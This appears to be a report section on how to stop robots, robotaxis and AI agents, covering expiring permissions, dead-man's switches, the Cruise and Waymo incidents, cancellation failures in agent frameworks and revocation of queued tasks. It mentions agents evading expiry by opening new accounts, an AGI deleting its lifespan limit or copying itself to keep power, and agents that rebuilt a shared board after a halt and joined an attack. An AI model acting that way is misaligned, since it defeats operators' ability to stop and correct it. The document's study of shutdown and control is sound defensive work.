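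The remedy is a rule that an agent can pass on no more time than it has left. If an agent's permission ends at time *E*, and at time *t* it asks for a credential lasting *T* for a helper, the helper's permission ends at *E* or *t* + *T*, whichever is earlier. The price-comparing agent would have to stop at noon, and so would any agent it started. Only someone outside the chain, such as the company, could grant more time. But the rule has to cover every way of getting permission, because an agent that can open a new account with its own password can get around it without delegating anything.

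A *heartbeat* is a signal sent at regular intervals, and a designer can make an agent's permission to act depend on it. The operator's system might renew the permission every minute and let it lapse after three missed signals. A heartbeat from the agent itself shows only that the agent is running, and an agent can keep sending it while deleting the wrong files. In a *dead-man's switch*, the signal has to come from a person or a separate monitor, and the system stops if the signal stops. Train drivers have long used a version of this, a pedal or handle that stops the train if the driver lets go. The control link of a radio-controlled machine works in much the same way.

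An operator who stops renewing a harmful agent's permission may have to wait up to one full renewal interval for it to stop. With a ten-minute permission, the pavement robot could drive for nearly ten minutes after the company decides to stop it, covering about a kilometre at 6 kilometres an hour. A ten-second interval would reduce this to about 17 metres, but any brief loss of signal would leave the robot standing in the street, possibly halfway over a crossing.

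Expiry is most useful for an *orphaned agent*, one still running after the person or program responsible for it has gone. An employee might start an agent to watch competitors' prices and then leave the company, or a parent program might crash while its helpers carry on. No one may notice until something goes wrong. If the helpers need a regular heartbeat signal from the parent program to keep running, they will stop after it crashes. The price-watching agent could run for years if renewal is automatic, so it also needs a maximum lifetime that only a named person can extend. Organisations like those in the Kiteworks survey, which had no tested way to shut down an active agent, would benefit most from such limits.

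A lapsed permission does not cancel what the agent has already done. If a purchasing agent's permission expires at noon, the supplier may still ship goods the agent ordered at 11:59. A connection the agent opened before noon may also stay open if the service checks credentials only at the start. Stopping all remaining activity takes extra work, such as having the service check the expiry time again before it carries out a queued task.

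### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent without an expiry runs down only if it spends more on computing than it earns. If an agent has $300 and spends $10 a day on computing, it will last 30 days. If it also earns $8 a day by selling a service online, it loses only $2 a day and will last 150 days. If it earns $10 a day, it breaks even and may never run down.

An agent with a balance of *B*, daily costs of *c* and daily income of *r* runs out of money in *B*/(*c* − *r*) days if its costs exceed its income. If they don't, waiting for the money to run out is pointless. Hardware failure may not stop the agent either, since hosting companies routinely replace broken servers and the agent could pay to move elsewhere.

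Income is also a poor guide to which agents ought to continue. An agent that makes its money through fraud may earn more than an honest one, and would then take longer to run down because it could buy more computing with the proceeds.

Galaxy 15 was in a similar position for a while. It ran on solar power and could have carried on as long as its panels faced the Sun. Its batteries could recharge, so they couldn't be relied on to run out. The satellite lost power because its wheels were using up a capacity that it couldn't restore without help from the ground. The mine protocol likewise requires irreversible exhaustion. If designers want run-down to serve as a backup for a self-funding agent, they need to make the agent depend on a resource that it cannot earn, buy or copy.

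An agent may never run out of money, but its hosting could still be set to expire without a person's approval. A hosting company could require a human account holder to confirm every month that the agent should continue, and suspend it otherwise. This would work only if the agent could not fake the confirmation or move to a host that didn't require one, and hosts that want the agent's business have a reason not to require it.

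### Whether an artificial mind should be mortal

So far the drawbacks of a built-in ending have been only practical, such as a stranded robot or a satellite that goes silent by mistake. Gibson, who writes on the ethics of artificial minds, asks whether such an ending could also wrong the system, in the case of an imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conscious and matters morally as much as a human being. The question does not apply to a land mine or Galaxy 15.

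Such an AGI might never age, since its owners could replace worn hardware and transfer the software. It could still be destroyed, but its death would not be inevitable. Gibson thinks this could also create an endless duty. If the AGI matters as a person does, the people around it ought to supply it with electricity and repairs, just as they ought to save someone from starving. A designer could avoid that burden by programming the AGI to shut down irreversibly at a certain age or after a certain number of operations.

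Gibson first has to show that giving an AGI a limited lifespan would harm anybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a choice made before someone exists often determines who will exist. If a person's life is worth living, it is hard to say they were harmed by a choice without which someone else would have been born instead. Gibson replies that adding a lifespan to finished code is more like altering an embryo than choosing a different one, because the same AGI would have existed either way and the designer has made it worse off. Gibson admits that such a large change might produce a different AGI, in which case the designer would be choosing which of two beings to create.

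The central argument is that death is normally bad and we should postpone it where we can. Altering an embryo so that the person lives 40 years instead of 80 seems plainly wrong. Gibson thinks giving an AGI a limited lifespan is worse because, unlike the human, the AGI would not otherwise have died.

Gibson considers several replies. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl held that death gives life urgency, since an immortal could put everything off. Gibson answers that an AGI need not be prone to procrastination and would still face external deadlines. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably dull once a person had done everything that mattered to them. An AGI might be especially prone to this because it may never forget what it has done, but it might also be incapable of boredom or keep finding new things to do. Gibson adds that if an ageless AGI did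 come to want its existence to end, it might be able to end it.

Lifespans also raise problems of fairness. If designers make every AGI ageless, the population could grow until power and materials ran short. If they give lifespans to only some AGIs, they need a reason for the difference, and Gibson regards price as a very bad one. Giving lifespans to all of them would at least treat them equally, though Gibson suggests that it might resemble genocide. That seems a stretch, because the legal definition requires an intent to destroy a group, and a designer could intend the population to last even though its members eventually die.

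The best argument for giving an AGI a limited lifespan is that it might seize power. Unlike a human tyrant, it could rule indefinitely, and a built-in death would limit the damage if other safeguards failed. Gibson accepts this benefit but points out that the AGI might delete the limit, copy itself or build a successor without one. Expiry in ordinary software agents has the same weaknesses, and they would presumably be worse in a system clever enough to take over a country. Gibson concludes that prudence may favour a lifespan, but that this isn't enough to justify harming the AGI, since the benefit goes mainly to humans.

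Limiting the lifespan of AGIs could be justified if the danger is serious. People accept some limits on their own lives for the safety of others, and even a small chance of permanent tyranny could outweigh strong objections. But a lifespan applies to every AGI, including the great majority that might never hurt anyone, so it is harder to justify than stopping one that already has.

Gibson is discussing an irreversible shutdown, which is a death. But when an ordinary permission expires, the system can remain intact, and its operator can restart it after finding the fault. A designer who accepted all of Gibson's arguments could still give an AGI a credential that expires every ten minutes, provided that somebody preserved its memory and intended to restart it.

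The case for letting a machine run down is weaker, although this can seem the gentlest way to stop it because nobody does anything to it. On Gibson's view, if an AGI mattered morally as much as a person, leaving it without power until it stopped for good would be like letting someone starve.

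## The case for bringing it to a safe state first

A forced stop and a run-down both halt the system regardless of where it is or what it is doing. If a delivery robot loses power on a tram line, it blocks the line whether an operator cut the power or the battery went flat. People who favour a staged stop would give the robot a few more seconds, or at most a few minutes, to reach a place where stopping does no new harm.

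On 4 July 2026 several driverless taxis had to be towed from the streets of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, said their batteries had died in heavy holiday traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Lurie later complained to the state that by the end of the fireworks autonomous vehicles were blocking key streets and shuttle buses could not get through. Dead batteries may account for only some of the blockages, but a car that runs down in a traffic lane stays there until someone tows it.

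### The sequence

A staged stop has four steps:

1. End the harmful action.
2. Reach a safe state.
3. Save the records that an investigation will need.
4. Remove power or permissions.

For the pavement robot, ending the harmful action means braking as soon as it hits someone. This can be as quick as a forced stop, so the disagreement with people who want to shut the robot off at once is about what should happen in the next minute or so. In a staged stop, the robot keeps its power while its software, or an employee watching through its cameras, checks whether it can safely stay where it is. If it is on a crossing, it moves to the kerb.

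The operator should cut the power last because the other steps need it. But the sequence also needs a time limit, because without one an operator could keep a dangerous machine running for a long time on the grounds that it was still looking for somewhere to stop. If the robot has not reached the kerb within, say, 30 seconds, the operator should cut the power wherever the robot is, because a robot that cannot finish such a short manoeuvre probably should not be attempting it.

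The same order makes sense for software. Suppose a payment agent has taken £500 from one account but not yet put it into another. If the operator revokes its permissions then, the money is missing from both accounts until somebody notices. In a staged stop, the operator would block new payments, complete or reverse the open one, save the log and then revoke the agent's credentials. A person or a separate program should handle the open payment, since an agent that has been sending money to the wrong people should not decide where the £500 goes.

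The European Union's AI Act adopts the idea of a safe state in Article 14(4)(e). Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing such a system must be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state. For software that screens job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk, a safe state might mean that recruiters take over the pending applications and nobody receives an automatic rejection in the meantime. The designer has to work out the safe state for each system.

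### Safe states for cars and drones

For automated vehicles, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. Depending on the car and what has gone wrong with it, this could mean stopping in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or in the lane it is already in. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines it as a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite its name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope. A car can therefore reach a minimal risk condition and still be stopped somewhere dangerous.

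A drone that shut off its motors in flight would fall on whatever was below. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do if it loses its radio link with the pilot. A small drone might hover for a few seconds in case the signal returns, climb above nearby trees and buildings, fly back to where it took off, and land. Operators of larger drones usually plan a lost-link route before the flight, so that air traffic controllers know where the aircraft will go if nobody can steer it.

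These procedures work only if their assumptions hold. Returning to the take-off point is a poor choice if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, and climbing is a poor choice under a bridge. If the drone has also lost its satellite positioning, it may not be able to find its way back, and landing straight down may be the best option. A designer can prepare for several such cases, but the drone still has to detect which one it is in.

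### The Cruise crash

The strongest counterexample to this view is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. An empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped, then injured her further by trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

A woman crossing the road against the pedestrian signal had walked across the robotaxi's lane and into the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

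| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Its software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

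The Cruise car would have avoided the collision if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, but it sped up slightly instead. After the collision, it first stopped for about a twentieth of a second. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and according to Cruise, this led the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of a mapping error.

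The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, or 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph. It could have gone on for as much as 100 feet, but her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin, which put the software into a degraded mode that brings the car gradually to a halt. One of the car's side cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person under the car.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. Their video was slightly delayed, and by the time they saw the woman land on the bonnet, the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited for them, they might have kept it still. When the emergency services arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to leave it in place while they freed her.

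### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. The company met officials that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. City transport, police and fire officials saw and discussed the dragging, according to Koopman's timeline. But Cruise did not point it out to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

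Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, and showed journalists a video that ended at impact. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) cites documents in which the company told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what it said Cruise had failed to disclose.

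Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise paid for the firm's review, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even on the most favourable reading, an official who knew only about the first stop would have thought that the car did roughly the right thing after the collision.

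Other Cruise cars kept running in the meantime. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall driving record. Koopman thinks Cruise should have taken the fleet off the road. A long record may show that such collisions are rare, but it gives little reassurance about what the same software would do after the next one.

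Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on 7 November, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The defect was that a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said that with the new software, the car in the 2 October collision would have stayed still.

Vogt resigned, and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce. It reportedly settled with the woman for $8 million to $12 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 726*. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

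### Why pulling over was the wrong safe state

Moving out of traffic lowers the risk that another vehicle will hit the stopped car but raises the risk to anyone lying beside or underneath it. Cruise's software reduced the first risk but increased the second. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone under the car.

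The software had data suggesting that a person was there. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the crash and lost her only as the Nissan threw her towards the car. Koopman describes the car as having in effect forgotten her, although someone who disappears from view a few feet ahead of a car just before it hits something is very likely what it hit. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

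He proposes that the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. In this case it would have waited a few seconds, plus the time someone needed to look at the video and decide. It would have blocked one lane of a city street at half past nine in the evening, a minor harm compared with the injuries the dragging caused.

Koopman suggests that earlier criticism about blocked streets may have pushed Cruise towards pulling its cars over quickly. San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about robotaxis stranded in traffic, and Welch describes an earlier software bug that stopped about a dozen Cruise cars in one intersection, blocking it for hours.

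People who would shut a machine off at once can cite this crash. If the rule had been to cut power to the wheels after any collision, the car would have stayed put without needing to identify what it had hit. Defenders of the staged stop can reply that the sequence was sound but Cruise picked the wrong safe state, since staying put can be a safe state too. The recall supports them, because Cruise fixed the problem by changing when the car pulls over.

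That reply is fair, but it concedes that a staged stop has more ways to go wrong and that the extra step did serious harm here. Cutting all the power would also have been a mistake, because the rescuers reached the remote staff through the car, and those staff could see the woman only through its cameras. The best response would have been to hold the car still, with its radio and cameras on, until somebody had freed her.

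### Robotaxis stalled in a blackout

Stopping in place caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

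Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops and some were ordinary waits in traffic. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

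The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since Waymo reported only 829 cars in its filing.

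None of these cars had hit anyone, so harm was not the reason they stopped, but the blackout shows what can happen when a whole fleet follows the cautious rule of waiting in place for a person. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at once.

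Suppose instead that 700 cars request help at once, and that each request takes one of the 70 operators 30 seconds. Each operator has ten requests to handle, so the last cars wait five minutes. By then the first cars may have reached another dark junction and sent another request. Waiting for a person is a sensible rule for one car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason.

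Emergency workers also had trouble reaching a person. One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required companies to staff a line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. But Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that remote operators sometimes could not move a stalled car, so firefighters had to move it themselves.

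The blackout is a poor argument for cutting the power, however. In over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops, the car later drove on by itself, which it could not have done if Waymo had shut it off. Crews had to retrieve the rest by hand, and SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals. If Waymo had sent a kill command to the whole fleet at 5 p.m., the city might have had to tow hundreds of cars during the blackout.

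Waymo eventually stopped a whole fleet in stages, telling the cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in waves. This was probably the right sequence, but it started almost an hour after the requests had surged. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change reduces the backlog by letting cars handle more dark junctions without confirmation, which is an improvement only if they handle them well.

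Waymo also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its rulemaking needed to address. But Koopman told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. His worry seems justified, because an earthquake could bring down the phone network along with the traffic lights, leaving cars unable to contact anyone for help just when ambulances most need clear roads.

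Regulators have also seen this problem outside blackouts. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including cars that blocked ambulances and cars that drove into active emergency scenes. A company that responded only to the blocked ambulances might make its cars quicker to move, and so bring back the risk of injuries like the woman's in 2023.

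### Knowing enough to choose

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was in 2023, but many of the Waymo cars that stalled in 2025 should have moved, so a rule to always pull over or always stay put would have failed in one of the two cases. The right choice depends on what is around the car, so either its software or a remote person has to know enough about the surroundings in time. Cruise's remote staff could see what had happened but connected too late. Waymo's could probably have answered most of the requests correctly, but there were too many of them.

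A fairly simple rule would have handled both cases. After hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until someone has checked around and underneath it. If it has stopped for any other reason, it moves out of the way when it can. The software only needs to detect a collision, not understand it, and Cruise's software had detected one. The rule would still leave a car blocking an ambulance after a minor bump, so the company would need enough staff to check quickly.

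Degraded hardware makes even this rule harder to follow. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, although the car's body partly hid the woman from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. If software can misread a collision when every sensor is working as designed, it is more likely to do so when one is failing. It might miss a collision, or report one that never happened and leave the car stopped in a traffic lane.

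A remote operator is only a partial remedy because they usually see through the same cameras as the software. If mud covers the lens, the employee in Arizona has no more information than the software does. Someone standing beside the car may know much more, which is a good reason to give bystanders and rescuers a way to speak to the operator. A separate, simple sensor can also help. In 2023, a check on whether the wheels were turning as expected cut the dragging short, even though the software had not detected that a person was under the car.

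The designer can also choose a safe state that a damaged machine can reach more easily. For the pavement robot with the failing range sensor, this would usually mean braking, locking its wheels and calling an employee. It should move to the kerb only if the employee can see that the way is clear or someone on the spot can push it. A robot this small can stand still safely in most places, so a staged stop is little better than a forced stop that leaves its radio and cameras on. The extra steps matter more for a car on a motorway, and most of all for a drone in flight.

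## How much more harm each way of stopping allows

Whether to cut the power, pull over first or wait depends partly on how dangerous the machine is each hour, how long it will keep running, how likely a stop order is to fail, and how much harm the stop itself may do. The comparison below is this report's own illustration and uses invented figures.

### Stopping the robot or waiting

Count harm in injuries as serious as the cyclist's broken shoulder in Jersey City, and let:

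- *r* be the average harm the robot does per hour while it keeps running;
- *L* be its mean remaining running time, in hours;
- *q* be the chance that a forced stop fails;
- *K* be the stopping harm, averaged over every occasion on which the operator orders a stop.

If the operator waits for the robot to run down, the expected harm is *r* × *L*. If the operator orders a forced stop, it is *K*, plus *q* × *r* × *L* for the chance that the order fails and the robot runs down anyway. The forced stop is better when

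(1 − *q*) × *r* × *L* > *K*

The left side is the harm that the stop prevents and the right side is the harm that it causes.

The rule assumes that the robot has the same chance of running down in every hour, as if a worn part might fail at any moment. A robot that has lasted three hours will therefore last, on average, as much longer as it would have from the start, so the operator learns nothing new about *L* by waiting an hour to see whether it stops by itself.

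Suppose the robot injures someone every 50 hours on average (*r* = 0.02), one forced stop in ten fails (*q* = 0.1), and stopping it where it is now causes 0.3 injuries on average (*K* = 0.3). If it has 50 hours left, a forced stop prevents 0.9 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.9 injuries, three times as many as it causes, so the operator should stop it. If it has 5 hours left, a forced stop prevents only 0.09 injuries, so letting it run down is better. The two options do equal harm when it has just under 17 hours left.

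A *K* of 0.3 is high for a pavement robot. It might suit one crossing a bus lane, where a driver would have to brake hard. On a quiet pavement *K* might be 0.01, and then the operator should stop the robot even with 5 hours left.

*K* should also include only how much more harm the robot would do by stopping now than by stopping on its own later. A robot left to run down could end up in the same bus lane. If it is likely to stop somewhere just as bad, *K* is zero, and any forced stop with a chance of working is better than waiting. Letting a reachable robot run down therefore makes sense only if it is in an unusually bad place now, which is also when moving it a few metres would help most.

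### When the danger grows

A failing sensor makes each hour more dangerous than the last. Suppose harm per hour starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.012 every hour. If the robot still has a constant hourly chance of running down, the expected harm from waiting is *r* × *L* + 0.012 × *L*². The second term contains *L* squared because a longer life adds more hours, and the added hours are more harmful than the earlier ones.

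With *L* = 5, waiting causes 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of an injury. A forced stop prevents nine-tenths of that, or 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 it causes. So the operator should stop the robot, although leaving it alone was better when the danger was steady. The break-even point drops from nearly 17 hours to about 4.5.

This reversal depends on nobody knowing when the robot will stop. If its battery were certain to last exactly 5 hours, waiting would cause 0.25 of an injury, a forced stop would prevent 0.225, and letting it run down would again be the better choice. If the robot instead has a constant chance of stopping each hour, with a mean of 5 hours left, there is about a 14 per cent chance that it will still be running after 10 hours, when it is seven times as dangerous as at the start. These long runs account for much of the expected harm. An operator who wants to wait therefore needs a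 reliable forecast that the system will stop soon. Engineers waiting for Galaxy 15 to lose power got the timing wrong twice.

### When a staged stop beats both

Suppose the robot can pull over to the kerb in a minute. Its stopping harm there is only 0.05, but pulling over needs more working parts, so the staged stop fails one time in five. The extra minute of driving adds about 0.0003 of an injury, small enough to ignore. The table gives the expected harm for each choice, assuming that if a stop fails, the robot keeps going until it runs down.

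| Case | Run-down | Forced stop | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady danger, 50 hours left | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Steady danger, 5 hours left | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Rising danger, 5 hours left | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The staged stop is best in every row, even though it fails twice as often as the forced stop, because it avoids most of the stopping harm. In the top row, the forced stop would be better if the staged stop failed more than 35 per cent of the time. Having the operator cut the power after the time limit described earlier reduces the staged stop's figure in that row from 0.25 to 0.13, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent.

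In these sums, the minute spent pulling over is no more dangerous than any other minute. In the Cruise crash it was far more dangerous, because a woman was under the car. If moving the robot has a one-in-three chance of injuring somebody, the staged stop's figure in the top row rises to about 0.58, and cutting the power is better.

### Whether a stop order ends a software agent's work

A failure to stop is usually harder to see in a software agent than in a robot, because the screen may show "cancelled" while a task carries on in the background. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, includes a small test of this. Each task had twelve stages, each of which wrote something, and the testers requested cancellation after the third. The system recorded all 24 runs as cancelled. In half of them, the task checked for a cancellation before each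 write and always stopped after stage three. In the other half, the task never checked and completed all twelve stages, making eight or nine writes after the system had responded to the cancellation.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a broader test, which covered six agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Frameworks provide controls for cancelling an agent, setting a time limit, or pausing it until a person approves an action. Khan tested whether anything could still happen after one of these controls reported a stop.

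For each test, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show the fault. The programs contained no AI model, because the stop controls belong to the framework and a model would only have added randomness. Each tool only added a line to a log, which showed whether the tool acted before or after the stop. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same result for each test in at least three separate computing environments.

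The results for cancellation depended on how the tool ran. A *blocking* tool runs on its own thread and does not return control until it finishes. An *asynchronous* tool returns control whenever it waits, so a cancellation can normally take effect at that point.

| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Time limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Tool still acts | Tool stops | Tool still acts |
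| LlamaIndex Workflows | Tool still acts | No result | Tool stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Tool still acts | Tool stops | Tool still acts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool still acts | Tool stops | Tool stops, or framework rejects the setting |
| CrewAI | Tool still acts | No result | Tool acts, and the error appears only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Tool still acts | Tool still acts |

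LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and their entries in the last column therefore count less against them. OpenAI's kit does not let a developer attach its time limit to a blocking tool, which is sensible because the limit could not be enforced. Khan tested particular releases, and later ones may behave differently.

These tests don't give a value for *q* directly, because each one either failed every time or never failed. For an agent in use, *q* depends on what the agent is doing when the order arrives. If it spends 30 per cent of its time inside blocking tools, an order that arrives at a random moment has up to a 30 per cent chance of leaving an action to take effect afterwards.

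A robot that ignores a stop order may drive for hours, but Khan says a failed cancellation usually lets through one action already in progress, such as a £20 refund or the deletion of a database. To estimate the harm, an operator should therefore multiply *q* by the harm of that action instead of by *r* × *L*. More than one action can get through, however, as in the *Nexus* tasks that made nine more writes.

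Khan also reports failures in 215 of 1,200 runs, but this 18 per cent rate should not be used as *q* because it concerns approval pauses. An agent may ask a person to approve one action while it has another under way. In the five frameworks that can pause before an action, the pause held back only the action awaiting approval, and the other went ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan tested four live models on tasks chosen to provoke this failure. GPT-4o produced 133 of the failures in 300 runs, and DeepSeek's model produced none. The pattern Khan was counting never appeared in customer-service tasks written by someone else, although GPT-4o sometimes issued two consequential actions together. The figure does show that an operator should not use an approval pause to stop an agent.

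Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found two direct reports of failed cancellations outside the laboratory. One described a LangGraph component that did not stop when cancelled, and the other described a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion. Two reports are very weak evidence of how often this happens, since many users would never notice.

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which must approve each action before the tool performs it and refuses everything from a cancelled run. It blocked the failures in all six frameworks. In a trial on customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond to each action and refused none of the 20 legitimate ones. But a tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate can act without approval unless the operating system blocks every other route. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has already approved.

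### Stopping one agent among several

When agents share information, the harm may continue even after an operator stops the right agent. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart-home service. A planning agent had written a faulty schedule, which an assistant read and used to control a desk lamp. A third agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. In the late-alert version, the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work.

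Blocking the schedule at that point did not protect the lamp, because the assistant already had the fault in its memory. An average of 13 more wrong commands reached the lamp in each run, the same as with no action. Stopping the whole team prevented all 13 but shut down the assistant. Blocking every device command also prevented them, but it stopped the third agent's ten legitimate commands too. Zhan and colleagues' own system, which records what each agent has read and stops only what the fault has reached, prevented the 13 wrong commands and allowed the ten legitimate ones.

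For software, then, *K* is often the healthy work that a stop interrupts, and a broad stop lowers *q* but raises *K*. If the worst outcome is a lamp that comes on at the wrong time, a narrow stop that misses something may be acceptable. If the agents are moving money, an operator would do better to stop the whole team first and restart the healthy agents later. A narrow stop also needs more preparation, because it works only if every message and action has passed through software that records it.

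The harm a stop command prevents also depends on how quickly it arrives. The first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, while the slowest 1 per cent of stop commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer. A stop command that takes two seconds would usually arrive before the lamp command, but it would be too late to prevent an action due one second after the alarm.

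Stopping every agent may not be enough if the conditions that produced the harm remain. Zhan and colleagues recount that, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company halted its experiments and wiped the shared storage that the agents had been using as a message board. Within two days, the company had started new agents and they had built another board. About 700 of these new agents went on to join the attack.

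An operator can also stop only the agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from those that share a platform under agreed rules and those that meet on the open internet. One organisation can act alone on the whole system only in the first case. In the other two, it can stop its own agent but has to ask somebody else to stop the agent that received its instructions.

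### The queued task that outlives its agent

An operator could do everything that seems necessary to stop an agent and still leave it able to cause harm. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample that fits the purchasing agent from earlier. Suppose the agent has reserved 500 chairs with a supplier and queued a message asking for the order to go through. The company then cancels the agent and gets a reply that the cancellation succeeded. It revokes the token the agent used to log in and sees that the agent's process has exited.

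The message is still in the queue. A worker program on another computer can pick it up, turn the reservation into an order and leave the company with 500 chairs. The worker does not need the agent's process to be running, and it may not need the token either, since the queue accepted the message while the token was valid. All three signs that the agent had stopped were accurate, but none of them showed whether a message it had already sent was still waiting to be processed.

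The company has to block any of the worker's tasks that rely on the cancelled agent's withdrawn permission and let the rest continue. If left alone, the worker may go on using that permission, but shutting it down as well would stop any orders it is handling for another department under a separate, valid permission.

### What quiescence requires

Zhu and Wang call the condition that the company needs *quiescence*, and they define it for one withdrawn permission at a time. It requires that:

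- the body that issued the permission has retired it and grants nothing further under it;
- every service that could carry out a protected action has put up a *fence*, a barrier that rejects any new request relying on the retired permission;
- each relevant request that a service accepted before its fence went up has a receipt and cannot lead to further actions;
- each credential, task, timer or reservation that carried the permission has closed, or has moved to another permission that is valid without it;
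- every message that was on its way between services has a known outcome.

The last condition is necessary because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. The fence matters because when a permission is retired at its source, the change takes time to reach other services. In the example, it might reach the supplier's system a minute later, and that system could accept the order during that minute.

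Their definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "stopped". Other work can continue under other permissions. A service may also carry out a request it accepted before the fence, so the supplier could still deliver the chairs if it had already accepted the order. The company would at least have a receipt for the order and could try to cancel it. Quiescence in the stricter sense, in which nothing begun under the permission can still take effect, would come only after the chairs were delivered or the order was cancelled.

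A checking program can return one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means the evidence is complete and every condition holds. *Not quiescent* means there is a known problem, such as an open task, even if other evidence is missing. *Indeterminate* means some evidence is missing or contradictory, but there is no known problem.

The third verdict, indeterminate, is the most useful in practice because it prevents an operator from treating silence as success. If a supplier's system offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check for pending orders, the company can't tell whether an order is about to go through. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the verdict then stays indeterminate however long the company waits. But many real services may offer too little information for any other verdict, and the operator would still have to decide what to do.

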